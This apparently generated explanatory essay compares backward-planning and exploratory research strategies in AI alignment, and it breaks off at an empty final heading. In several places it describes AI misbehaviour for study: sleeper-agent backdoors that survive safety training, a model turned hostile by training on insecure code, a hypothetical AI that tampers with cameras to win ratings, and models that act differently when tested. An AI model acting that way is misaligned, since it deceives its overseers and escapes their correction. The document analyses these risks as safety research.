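# Top-down and bottom-up research strategies in AI safety, and the risk of correlated agendas

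## Two ways of choosing what to work on

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. Researchers approach this problem in very different ways, from mathematical theories of what an agent is to experiments on commercial chatbots, and they disagree about how to choose among them. Some start from the alignment problem and reason backward to a task they can do now. Others start from a technique or puzzle that interests them and look for its use later. There is also a worry that if many researchers take up the same few targets, they may make the same mistakes, and few will be left to try the long shots.

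The choice is harder because AI safety researchers can't readily see which approach is working, as researchers in most of machine learning can. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, notes that people who design model architectures try to lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), and people who make models run faster measure throughput. Marks then imagines an alignment researcher trying to explain the job to a friend. Stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules isn't quite the aim. Curing models of flattery, or of cheating on coding tasks, is only part of it, because those are test cases for a general solution, and fixing one but not the other might or might not count as real progress.

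In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute attribute the difficulty to a lack of direct feedback. Researchers want to know whether an advanced model will act against its makers' intentions once it is in use, but nobody can safely test this by putting such a model where it could do serious harm. So they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal workings and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the real case. Experts can reasonably disagree about that judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues think human judges may make systematic errors in it.

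Experts disagree about how much of the alignment problem remains. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because current strategies seemed good enough to make more speculative alignment work pointless. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The same article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. People also use the word "alignment" to mean different things. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates reliability at tasks, sound social judgement and the avoidance of an AI takeover, and leaves open whether progress on one hinders progress on another.

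### Perez's two modes

Because there is so little to measure, researchers choose projects largely by judgement, and few describe in detail how they do it. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, did so in *How I select alignment research projects*, a 2024 interview with Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni, where he described two modes.

In the top-down mode, he thinks of a problem he wants to solve and then of an approach that would make progress on it. Alignment researchers often call this backchaining. They start from the outcome they want, ask what would bring it about, and repeat the question until they reach something they can do now. Suppose the outcome is that a company can tell, before releasing a model, whether it has a hidden goal. The company needs a test, and to trust the test, researchers need models that certainly have hidden goals. They have no ready supply of such models, but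 a small team could train one on purpose, so that becomes the project. Perez's team had just finished something close to this, the "sleeper agents" study, in which standard safety training sometimes failed to remove hidden behaviour from a model.

In the bottom-up mode, Perez notices that a technique seems to work or that a result looks odd, and investigates further. He has a rough idea of why the area matters, but works out the details while the experiments are running or afterward. This is forward-chaining, which means developing a promising result and then reasoning toward its uses. Bottom-up research also includes open-ended exploration, which is looser than what Perez described because the researcher follows curiosity or confusion with no target fixed in advance.

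Perez's example of the bottom-up mode was situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. If a model can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Perez knew that other people cared about this, but he had not ranked it against other problems or spent half a day reading about it. He woke up with an idea for a question, put it to some models, and saw something interesting in the answers. Such a trial might take a few hours, sometimes only a few messages. After about a day of experiments, he would write up the results with a motivation, send the document to people inside and outside Anthropic, and use their comments to help decide whether to continue. The theory of change, an explicit account of how the research would lead to its intended result, therefore came after the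 first experiments.

Work on adversarial robustness, which means keeping a model well behaved when people deliberately try to trick it, mixed the two approaches. Perez chose the topic top-down because he expected successful tricks to do real damage soon, but his team chose the method bottom-up. They could train the model itself to resist, set a monitor to watch it in use, or look for warning signs in its internals. They had no argument from first principles for any of these, so they tried things and followed what worked. Balesni suggested classing such projects as top-down, since the topic came first. Perez would not generalise, because the topic of the situational-awareness project had not been at the top of any list, and he could not say which approach he used more.

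Projects also shift from one mode to the other. During an internship at DeepMind, Perez wanted a set of hard questions that nobody knew the answers to, so he could test ways of supervising AI on matters people cannot check. He looked through search-engine queries with little success until a colleague suggested asking a language model to write the questions. The model did this so well that the team changed direction and wrote a paper on using language models to find failures in other language models.

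Perez thought the choice between the two modes should depend on how much of an area is unexplored and how urgent its problems are. Around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, few alignment researchers worked on language models, and a day of trying things produced more progress than a day of careful thought. Each clearly stronger generation, or new ability such as handling images or running code, brings back some of that situation. The case for top-down work is stronger when others have already done the easy work in an area, or when problems are urgent. If companies must solve certain safety problems before they build larger models, researchers have to take problems in the order in which they will arise. A new model can bring unexplored abilities and urgent dangers at the same time, which gives researchers reasons for both modes.

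He also favours quick experiments. He considers it a warning sign if each round takes more than a day, and a worse one if the first result takes a month. He allows for exceptions, perhaps including reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), which probably took OpenAI's staff many months before it succeeded. He doesn't recommend a purely bottom-up approach to junior researchers without a mentor, but he thinks the approach is underrated. He has watched newcomers spend a month or more reading critiques of every research direction, and lose heart, when they could have run a first experiment in an hour.

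### Short of ideas or short of execution

One commenter under the transcript said the method would lead to mediocre projects that reliably yield publications but that someone else would have done anyway. Perez replied with caveats he wished he had given in the interview. He wrote that forward-chaining was controversial among researchers who post their work on the Alignment Forum website, though less so among people who work on language models. He added that working backward was standard on the forum and that he had done it himself.

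Perez guessed that part of the disagreement was about what the field lacks. He thought some fairly promising agendas already existed and hardly anyone was carrying them out, so a quick, competent person might double the good work on one of them. He said this is the wrong approach for somebody who thinks the existing agendas are poor or already have more people than they deserve.

He suggested thinking about this using a blog post by the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2017) on credit in deep learning. Dettmers argues from thought experiments that having an idea, communicating it and making it work deserve equal credit for the idea's eventual impact, because each is useless without the others. If one person has all the ideas, a thousand communicate them and a thousand build them, the person with the ideas gets a third of the credit and each builder gets one three-thousandth. If instead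 a thousand people have ideas and only one builds them, the builder gets a third. A researcher who wants to have an impact should therefore do whichever of these kinds of work is scarce.

The equal thirds are an assumption that nobody measured. The bigger problem in applying the scheme to alignment is that it treats the head counts as known. Perez and his critics disagree about whether the field has plenty of good ideas, so two people can accept Dettmers's reasoning in full and draw opposite conclusions from it. Without an agreed measure of progress, neither side can easily show that the other is wrong.

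### What the distinction is not

It is tempting to hear "bottom-up" as "experimental" and "top-down" as "theoretical". The direction of reasoning is a separate matter from the kind of work. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes empirical alignment research, which other people can evaluate much as they evaluate ordinary science, from conceptual research, where they have to rely mostly on thinking about it. Conceptual researchers try to find the right concepts or problem statements, often with the help of mathematics. (Carlsmith counts a finished proof as ordinary science, since others can check it; deciding what is worth proving is the conceptual part.) All four combinations occur:

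- Backward, empirical: a team trains a model with a hidden behaviour to learn whether safety training would remove it.
- Backward, conceptual: a team splits the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and works out what would prove each.
- Bottom-up, empirical: a team trains a model on insecure code and notices that it has become hostile in conversation.
- Bottom-up, conceptual: a mathematician works on how minds form abstractions before knowing which part of alignment the answer would help.

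Jacob Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, describes how the AI Security Institute splits safety claims into smaller problems. The team can work on these problems in parallel and test solutions with experiments as well as proofs, so a project that begins with conceptual work doesn't have to stay conceptual.

The insecure-code result comes from the nonprofit Truthful AI. Jan Betley, a researcher there, called it "a totally accidental finding" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The team had been studying how much models know about themselves. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, then asked it to rate its own alignment. It gave itself 40 out of 100. That made them curious enough to ask it harmless questions, and it gave plainly malicious answers 20% of the time on a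 selected set of these and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Although the finding was an accident, it came from research on a related question. The team asked for the rating because they already cared whether a model knows when it is misaligned.

"Top-down" and "bottom-up" also have meanings in AI that are unrelated to choosing projects. The essay *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals* uses "bottom-up" for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network by starting from its small parts. Top-down interpretability starts from patterns across the whole network that correspond to a concept such as honesty. In machine ethics, top-down design means writing moral rules into a system, while bottom-up design means having the system learn from cases.

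### Shared targets and long shots

Ten neighbours are looking for a lost cat. One thinks she saw it by the river, so all ten search there. Each has chosen sensibly, but if she was mistaken, none of them will find it. An eleventh takes a bus to the house where the cat's owners lived until last year. The trip will probably waste an afternoon, but if the cat has gone back there, nobody else would have found it.

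A research agenda is the set of questions, methods and assumptions that guides a person's or group's work over years. Correlated agendas tend to succeed or fail together because they share assumptions, methods, mentors, funders or evidence. A high-variance bet is a project that will probably yield nothing but would matter a great deal if it worked.

Correlation also distorts what people conclude from results. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if studies rely on the same assumption and a reader treats them as independent, the overall verdict can be badly overconfident even when each study is correct within its stated uncertainty. Their example of a whole field going wrong is the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. Physicists corrected that error because they could run experiments and revise their theories. A mistaken verdict that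 a powerful AI is safe might lead a company to release it before anyone could correct the mistake.

Agendas can become correlated when many researchers work on the same narrow target problem, a precisely stated problem that stands in for part of alignment. Marks proposes a problem of this kind for alignment auditing, the practice of inspecting a model for concerning goals or habits. Researchers would build tools, and a tool would count as progress if it helped an automated auditor catch more flaws on a standard set of test models. This would let researchers compare methods that they currently can't. Marks also warns that if researchers planted the flaws in all the test models, the whole field may perfect tools that find planted flaws and miss natural ones.

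If another group is already pursuing the same idea and Perez cannot join them, he prefers to leave it to them and is glad to be free for something else, which spreads researchers out. But he also picks topics that people around him already discuss, and lets a circle of trusted readers help decide which projects to continue. If a hundred researchers relied on the same circle, their projects would come to share its tastes, however varied their first ideas had been. Perez also argued for more bottom-up work on the margin, given what he saw others doing, and that advice could be right for the next person to enter the field but wrong if everyone followed it at once. A single researcher can choose an approach by considering their own skills, their mentors and what others have neglected. Evidence is needed for a different question, which is what mix of working backward, forward-chaining and open-ended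 exploration serves the field as a whole.

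## Arguments for working backward from the alignment problem

*My research methodology* (2021) gives one of the most detailed accounts of working backward. Paul Christiano, who wrote it, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical work. He starts from an outcome he wants to avoid, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He calls this egregious misalignment, and he looks for a training method where nobody can tell a plausible story of how the method would lead to it. The method also has to be competitive, so that companies don't give up much usefulness by adopting it.

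Most safety techniques depend on facts about neural networks that researchers don't yet know, such as how the networks change as they grow. Christiano wants a method that works however those facts turn out. This is a higher standard, and perhaps an impossible one, but he thinks it could make the research easier. It often takes less time to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. He can also reason about simple, extreme cases instead of guessing what future AI will look like, because the method has to work in those cases too.

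### Proposing a method and breaking it

Suppose a company trains a model to predict what its cameras will show after an AI acts. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI carries out the plan with the highest predicted rating. Christiano then looks for a way this could go wrong. The predictive model may come to model the world more accurately than the raters do. Some plans might then give the AI influence by means no rater would notice, such as changing a few settings so that an outside attacker can get into the company's computers. The AI could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show a scene more pleasing than any real future. That plan would get the highest rating, so the AI would choose it.

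Christiano thought something like this would probably happen eventually, though he was far from certain. Plausibility was enough for him to reject the method and look for another.

An obvious fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out what they missed. Christiano also looked for a case where this fails. The AI may have found its model of the world through a search too large to divide into pieces that assistants could check. The model would include things no camera sees, such as what code is running on a computer. If the company refuses to use a model it can't check, it falls behind its competitors. But if it uses the model, the AI may again find a plan that tampers with the cameras, and the assistants can't see the part of the model that would reveal the tampering.

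His next fix was to search only for models that a person could understand. He thought of a counterexample in which an AI predicts everything by simulating atoms, but then realized that a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. A weaker counterexample still worked, in which the AI relies partly on concepts that are alien to people, so he went back to revising the method.

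If he reaches a precise method that he still can't break, he stops, and the next step is to build it. If every method fails, he tries to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why alignment may be impossible without a further assumption about the world. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%.

The method's weak point is that it relies on judging whether a failure story is plausible. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he knew when a story was convincing enough to make him drop a method, and Christiano replied that he considers a story plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He compares this to the early days of cryptography, when people had no definition of security and told stories about how someone might learn a secret. But nobody can write out a whole world the way a theorist who claims that an algorithm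 is slow on some network can write out that network in full. Two people could therefore use Christiano's method carefully and disagree about whether a proposal had failed.

He didn't intend it to replace experiments. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, and he expected practical work to require far more resources than theory even if theory succeeded.

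### Starting from the failure

Researchers can also start with a story of how AI goes badly and look for the step that is easiest to prevent. Suppose companies build very capable AI, training gives it large-scale goals, these goals differ from what people want, and it gains enough control to pursue them. Commercial pressure makes the first step hard to prevent, so a researcher might ask how to keep a system's goals small in scope. People can usually describe a failure they expect more specifically than a success they hope for, and each step in the failure is a place to intervene. Preventing one such failure may be enough if disaster otherwise seems unlikely, but it won't help much if AI could go badly in many other ways.

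Adam Shimi's *The "Backchaining to Local Search" Technique in AI Alignment* (2020) describes a way to check whether a feared behaviour could arise. Neural networks learn by local search, meaning that training makes many small changes in whatever direction improves the score. The technique, which Shimi learned from the researcher Evan Hubinger, is to ask how this process could produce the behaviour. In one example, a system scores points whenever its camera shows a man called Tom smiling, so it could do very well by putting a photograph of Tom in front of the lens. Shimi argues that training could settle on this trick because any small change to it would lower the score and making a real person smile is much more complicated.

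This explains why training would preserve the trick once a system learned it, but not how the system would learn it, since moving the photograph halfway to the camera earns no reward. Shimi's better evidence is a list of real systems that have gamed their scores. The technique also assumes that future AI will learn roughly as current AI does.

Supporters of working backward say it keeps people from studying the wrong concepts. A researcher might spend years studying what a chatbot wants when no workable plan for safe AI depends on the answer. Starting from a plan would avoid this, provided the plan is right. A group that believes a safe AI needs a goal written entirely in mathematics will dismiss most work on today's models. If that belief is wrong, the group may have dismissed the evidence that could have corrected it.

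### What researchers do without a target

The main argument for working backward is that researchers without a target drift toward whatever is easy. Alignment researcher John Wentworth makes this argument in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), comparing the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

A field can drift toward easy problems even if nobody in it is lazy. Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, ARC's problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. She learns why it is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance work. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and gets some small results. Funders can see that Bob is making progress on something, but can't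 easily tell whether it will ever matter. They keep funding him, and after enough rounds of this, most of the people left are working on easy problems.

Wentworth also thinks that people turn away from hard problems when they see no way to start. In his example, Carol is working on the same problem as Alice when she realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders whether she could do without reliable sensors, has no idea how to begin, and within seconds goes back to something easier. She justifies this afterward, perhaps by saying that her simpler version of the problem will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the rest.

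Alice, Bob and Carol are invented, and Wentworth openly assumes that the field has drifted. He also grants that the easy problems could be the right ones. His model therefore explains how a field could drift without its researchers noticing, but it can't establish that alignment research has. The model also poses a problem for people who recommend working backward, because Alice followed that advice and left alignment research as a result. If funders only support people with results, telling more newcomers to aim at the hard problem will mostly cause more people to leave as she did. Wentworth wants to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who in his experience do see ways to start, and to keep them mostly separate from the existing field.

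Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its theoretical work on alignment, had complained of the same neglect two years earlier, predicting "death by problem not assailed". In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he goes through about a dozen plans and asks whether each would help with what he calls the sharp left turn, a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the good behaviour it learned in training does not. A truthful AI would be useful, for example, but he sees no way to keep a system aimed at truth through such a change, when nobody knows how to keep it aimed even at something as simple as making diamonds. He supports work on reading models' internals but thinks most of it aims too low.

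Soares would start to think the odds were good if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas, all aimed at the hard problem, even if he doubted each agenda individually.

He wrote most of the essay as conversations with imaginary versions of real researchers, and warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them. One of the real researchers replied that the sharp left turn was unlikely, and that it made more sense to solve the problems they did expect. Researchers can all work backward from the alignment problem and still arrive at different tasks, because they disagree about what will go wrong.

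### Whether easy problems give better feedback

People usually defend tractable work by arguing that researchers need feedback and can get it there. Carlsmith adds that if AI systems can safely do much of the work that people can check, they may then help automate conceptual research.

Stuart Armstrong, whose emails Soares quotes, came to prefer experiments after many years of theoretical work. His group gave an image classifier pictures in which a face's expression always matched the word written on it, then pictures in which the two disagreed. They wanted the classifier to recognise that it could have learned either feature. Armstrong said that such experiments had already improved the group's theory. Soares thought the method was a useful small tool but had little to do with aiming a very capable AI at anything at all.

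Wentworth's late-2021 essay *The Plan* compares this sort of progress to improving the range of gliders in the hope of reaching the moon. He does think engineering is useful for showing people what they don't understand. For instance, failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors.

He later tried to get this kind of feedback himself. In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, he reports that he and his colleague David Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor based on their theory of how concepts form. They took the quickest and crudest option at every step, expecting that the editor probably wouldn't work but that they would learn from the failure. It worked badly, they learned very little, and they now consider the project "a pretty major mistake". One rushed project can't settle the argument, but it shows that building something doesn't guarantee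 useful feedback. It is also a mild warning about the theory, which was still hard to apply after years of work.

### Long chains

The longer a plan is, the more chances it has to fail. If a plan has five independent steps and each has an 80% chance of holding, the whole plan has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). With ten such steps, the chance is about 11%. Steps often aren't independent, which can help. If all five depended only on one assumption with an 80% chance of being true, the plan would also have an 80% chance. Revising the plan helps too. If researchers notice every broken step in time and can repair half of them, the chance of each step holding rises to 90%, and a plan with five independent steps has about a 59% chance.

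ARC's current plan is an example of a long chain. A researcher there, writing in a personal capacity, describes it in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The group hopes to watch a model during training, record the structure that training builds into it, and use this to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate.

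ARC has made the most progress on estimating a network's average output from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For one simple type of network, averaged over random weights, its method is more efficient than running the network on random inputs. The next task is to improve such estimates by using the structure of a trained network, but ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this. It has spent very little time on real-world data and, recently, very little on defining the behaviour it wants to reward. An optional part of the plan is to detect when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons, but nobody has managed to state this goal mathematically.

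Wentworth gets around the arithmetic by not depending on one chain. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), he suggests making several plans and working on the obstacles that most of them share. He imagines someone in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier from solid materials, before anyone knows the steps. This person could learn to make prototypes quickly from odd materials and to measure the electric fields inside them, which would help on almost any route. Hindsight makes such an example easier to choose, so Wentworth's own experience is a better test. He had planned to align AI with human values, then came to prefer an AI that accepts correction. He could keep most of his agenda because both plans required him to understand how minds form abstractions.

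He also points out that Christiano and another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, had moved toward similar problems, and takes this as evidence that he had found a real bottleneck. The evidence would be stronger if the three had worked in isolation, but they belong to the same small community, so their agreement may partly come from correlated agendas.

Dmitry Vaintrob argues against complete plans in *Alignment is not all you need*. He was responding to an article by Adam Jones, who had looked for plans that cover the whole AI safety problem and found no clear, well-publicised ones. Vaintrob had seen the same wish for complete plans in the discussion of an exercise where people tried to plan every move in a puzzle game level before making any. They found it hard, and some readers concluded that alignment researchers should get better at such planning. Vaintrob concluded that researchers should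 avoid problems they have to solve on the first try. A complete plan would also tie researchers to their present ideas, so planners would also be subject to the streetlight effect.

Raemon, who had proposed the exercise, replied that researchers should work backward from the key problems but also forward through nearby goals that give some feedback. Raemon said they should expect to change course but keep a concrete picture of how the pieces might fit together. Vaintrob thought the two of them largely agreed.

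### Faked plans

People can also fake a backward plan. A student who enjoys training small chess models might write in a grant application that the models will show how networks plan, that this will help companies detect scheming AI, and that this will make the world safer. If the student chose the models first and thought of the uses later, this is forward-chaining presented as backchaining. Other people start from the goal but pass over a step that nobody knows how to take. An honest planner is usually pleased when someone points out the broken step, because it may save them months. Someone with a fake plan is more likely to get annoyed, or to agree and carry on as before.

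For new and independent research, a genuine backward plan is probably best, honest curiosity comes next, and a fake plan is worst. Curious people pick up information that may later improve a plan or lead to one, while people with fake plans have a reason to ignore it. This ranking is a judgement from experience, without data behind it. Funders who demand a backward plan from every applicant may lead curious researchers to fake one. Perez writes up a motivation after the first experiments, but it isn't fake, because he is open about the order.

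### What Christiano and Wentworth think now

Christiano still thinks some people should attack the core of the alignment problem directly, but he wants most researchers to do other work. He has returned to ARC as executive director, and in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. He sees ARC as a backup for that case and gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. His 2021 estimate was higher, but it was for finding any method that looked as if it worked, with no deadline.

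In a footnote, Christiano says he underrated scientific understanding in 2016. He now thinks it should be the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort going to the best prospects for fundamentally new methods. But he doesn't think the work on new methods should wait for more feedback. A model that hacks a website to get a better score and one that tries to take over a government might differ mainly in how capable they are, so watching current methods fail may not teach anyone how to replace them. He also expects people to be short of time and attention when current methods fail, and would rather do some of the thinking beforehand.

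Wentworth has changed his plan less. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he still wants to understand abstraction well enough to find a good target among an AI's own concepts and point the AI at it. His standard example of abstraction is a gas in a box. Collisions between the molecules soon make their individual movements unpredictable, so any observer, human or machine, is left with the same few useful facts, such as the total energy and the number of molecules. He hopes other concepts arise in a similar way, which would help people recognise them inside an AI.

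Working backward has brought Wentworth to a problem that requires work he calls "very exploratory", and he doesn't know what the next piece of the theory will look like. A commenter objected that Wentworth was moving straight from a few examples to a general theory, and should first study many particular concepts in detail. The commenter had tried this with the meanings of words, and then doubted that Wentworth's theory was much progress.

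## Arguments for open-ended exploration and against shared narrow targets

Wentworth's plan led him to exploratory work, but other researchers think some people should start with exploration. Some say the field's concepts are too muddled to plan with, and others say nobody can plan a breakthrough. Another worry concerns the field as a whole. Even if every researcher planned well, those who adopted the same narrow target would also adopt the mistakes built into it.

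### Planning with the wrong concepts

In 2018 Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) finished a series of essays on embedded agency. In standard mathematical models, a rational agent is like a person playing a video game, who sits outside the game and can in principle know all of it. A real AI system is part of the world it acts on and too small to hold a complete model of that world. Christiano encountered the same problem with his AI that simulates atoms. Garrabrant and Demski describe an imaginary embedded agent, Emmy, and admit they don't understand how she weighs her options, models herself or breaks a problem into parts.

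The last essay in MIRI's series, *Embedded Curiosities*, explains why the series presents these questions as puzzles instead of steps in a plan for safe AI. Garrabrant and Demski thought researchers were using the wrong basic concepts of agency, because those concepts stop working once the agent is part of the world. It would be bad if developers were still using them when they built powerful systems, and developers probably wouldn't correct them along the way, since brute-force search can produce intelligence without an understanding of agency, as it did when human brains evolved. Readers who look for a plan tend to miss this and connect each research problem to a particular accident, as if MIRI feared that someone would write a future AI in second-order logic.

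They argue for curiosity on practical grounds. Someone who has to show how a problem leads to safe AI wants to reach firm conclusions early, and so is tempted to rely on shaky premises. A curious person goes back to the part that doesn't make sense and rechecks the assumptions.

This claim is modest, since MIRI recommends curiosity only some of the time, as a counterweight to practical thinking, and the essay acknowledges that curiosity isn't the ultimate reason for choosing these topics. The claim is also psychological and rests on the writers' own experience. People who work backward say their method also protects researchers from studying the wrong concepts. Both sides could be right, because their methods catch different mistakes. Someone working backward may notice that no step of the plan depends on a certain concept, but is less likely to notice when every step depends on a confused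 one.

*The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* gives a possible example. It argues that alignment researchers sometimes confused themselves by rewording their ideas to suit machine-learning researchers. One resulting term is "goal misgeneralization", for a system that learns a goal that fits its training but pursues the wrong thing in new situations. The term suggests that there is a correct way to generalize, but according to the essay, the deeper problem is that nobody has clearly defined one. Armstrong's image classifier is a simple case, because nothing in its first set of pictures determined whether it should classify by the face or by the word written on it.

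A researcher who accepts the term will look for a training method that generalizes correctly, while one who finds it puzzling will ask what "correctly" means. Pursuing that question could take years and lead nowhere. In the meantime, an engineer could get a usable classifier by adding training pictures in which the face and the word disagree.

### Breakthroughs nobody could plan

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had shifted its main aim from fully reverse-engineering neural networks to more targeted work. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, was sceptical of the team's reasoning, which had covered theories of change, comparative advantage and whether work would produce benefits within ten years. He thinks such reasoning steers people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. A version of the claim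 that he called provocative is that it is nearly impossible to find a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and certainly not before they had the theories.

A comment under *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes the same argument with other examples: nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds.

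Newton, Darwin and Galileo are good evidence that research can matter without a theory of change, but a poor guide to how often it does, because we rarely hear about equally curious people who found nothing. Unlike Newton, alignment researchers need to solve a particular problem, perhaps within a few years, so a brilliant discovery about something else may not help them.

The argument also applies to almost any topic, so it is little help in choosing one. The commenter who wrote about electricity went on to defend interpretability as the best way to a principled understanding of deep learning, which is the kind of reason a planner would give. The commenter also conceded that people were probably putting too much weight on interpretability, judging by how many junior researchers had chosen it.

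Rohin Shah replied to Ngo that nearly all progress in the world is incremental, so people who think incremental work can succeed should generally favour it. He added that many people expect such work to reduce the risk substantially, and don't believe that everyone will die unless somebody understands intelligence from first principles. Ngo said he didn't believe that either, but he thought a contribution is reliably good only if the researcher is trying to do something principled. He put only mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations (the mathematical study of agency that MIRI is known for) in that class, and couldn't tell whether most other safety work was good, bad or neither. Shah accepted that this other work might backfire, as almost anything might, but expected it to reduce the risk substantially overall.

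By this point they were arguing mainly about the value of ordinary safety work, not about Newton. Someone who agrees with Shah about that could still agree with Ngo about how breakthroughs happen. Shah also pointed out that the "engineering" in this debate includes much of what most people would call science.

Another commenter objected that curiosity had helped create the danger, suggesting that AI progress came mainly from people who wanted to uncover deep truths until commercial motives took over in recent years. Curiosity can also do harm within safety research. If researchers solve the problems that company leaders can see, the leaders may feel ready to release a system whose less visible problems remain. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, but that the rise of deep learning put this on hold while the field pursued scores that were easier to read.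 On his account, the pursuit of measurable targets produced the danger. He allowed that it is easy to explain the past to suit one's own theory, and neither he nor the commenter had checked the history.

### What people stop thinking about

*Please don't throw your mind away*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, is about how joining the field affects people. Most of it is a dialogue with a newcomer who is learning machine learning because it seems useful for alignment. The newcomer saw a video of an octopus swirling strangely and has a theory that it was trying to scare off predators, but has stopped thinking about animal behaviour to make time for machine learning. Benson-Tilsen is worried that the newcomer gave up this interest, but doesn't object to the machine learning itself.

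He separates playful thinking, which needs no justification, from thinking that people do because the world is in danger. In the second kind he includes real thinking, both working backward and forward-chaining, but also the mere rehearsal of arguments from blog posts. He believes people have a sense of what is worth thinking about that they can't put into words, and that they can no longer use it if every thought needs a purpose. Play also lets them practice choosing problems, a skill they especially need in a field without settled methods.

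In a comment on *Please don't throw your mind away*, one reader describes asking whether each new idea would help with the goal. This rules out almost all of them, and the reader trims and twists the few that remain until they sound useful. Another reader points out that even very good ideas start out unpromising and full of problems, so anyone who applies this test after a few seconds will drop them too soon. These are personal reports, mostly from people who liked the essay. They make the effect believable but don't show how common it is or how many of the abandoned ideas were good.

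### The maze experiment

Experimental evidence suggests that aiming straight at a goal can make it harder to reach, though this evidence comes from computer programs. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. An evolutionary method repeatedly scores a population of networks and makes slightly altered copies of the best ones. The usual score is closeness to the goal, which here was how near the robot was to the exit when its time ran out.

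The mazes had dead ends that ran close to the exit. A robot stuck in one of them scored better than a robot on the correct path, which at first led away from the exit, so selection filled the population with robots in dead ends. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together first to get out.

Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit. It scores a robot by how far its final position is from the positions that other robots have reached, counting both the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries. If x is the robot's final position and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest of the others, the score is their average distance from x:

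ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Once several robots have ended up in a dead end, another robot that ends up there scores badly, so selection favours robots that get somewhere new. The search stops when a robot reaches the exit, but the exit has no other role. As a check, Lehman and Stanley also ran a version that chose networks at random.

| Maze | Scored by closeness to the exit | Scored by novelty | Chosen at random |
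|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs succeeded, after 56,334 trials on average | 40 of 40, after 18,274 trials on average | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not run |

In the hard maze, closeness to the exit guided the search no better than chance. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* suggests that closeness to a goal becomes a less useful guide as the goal becomes more ambitious.

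The last row of the table matters most for research. With two outer walls removed, a robot could keep reaching new places in the empty space outside without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search then nearly always failed, and its small lead over the usual method was not statistically significant. Research also offers many ways to keep producing something new without learning anything. Experiments that can fail and proofs that can turn out wrong may keep a curious researcher from doing this, but conceptual research often has neither.

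Lehman and Stanley also had to decide what counted as new, and they chose the robot's final position because the task was to reach a place. When they judged novelty only by comparing robots' distances from the exit, the search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. So novelty search worked best when somebody already knew which differences mattered.

Scoring by closeness to the exit is different from working backward from it. A person with a map could trace the path back from the exit, and the dead ends would hardly matter. The failure in the maze is more like what could happen when a field adopts a narrow target problem and rewards whoever gets nearest to solving it.

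### How a shared target spreads its mistakes

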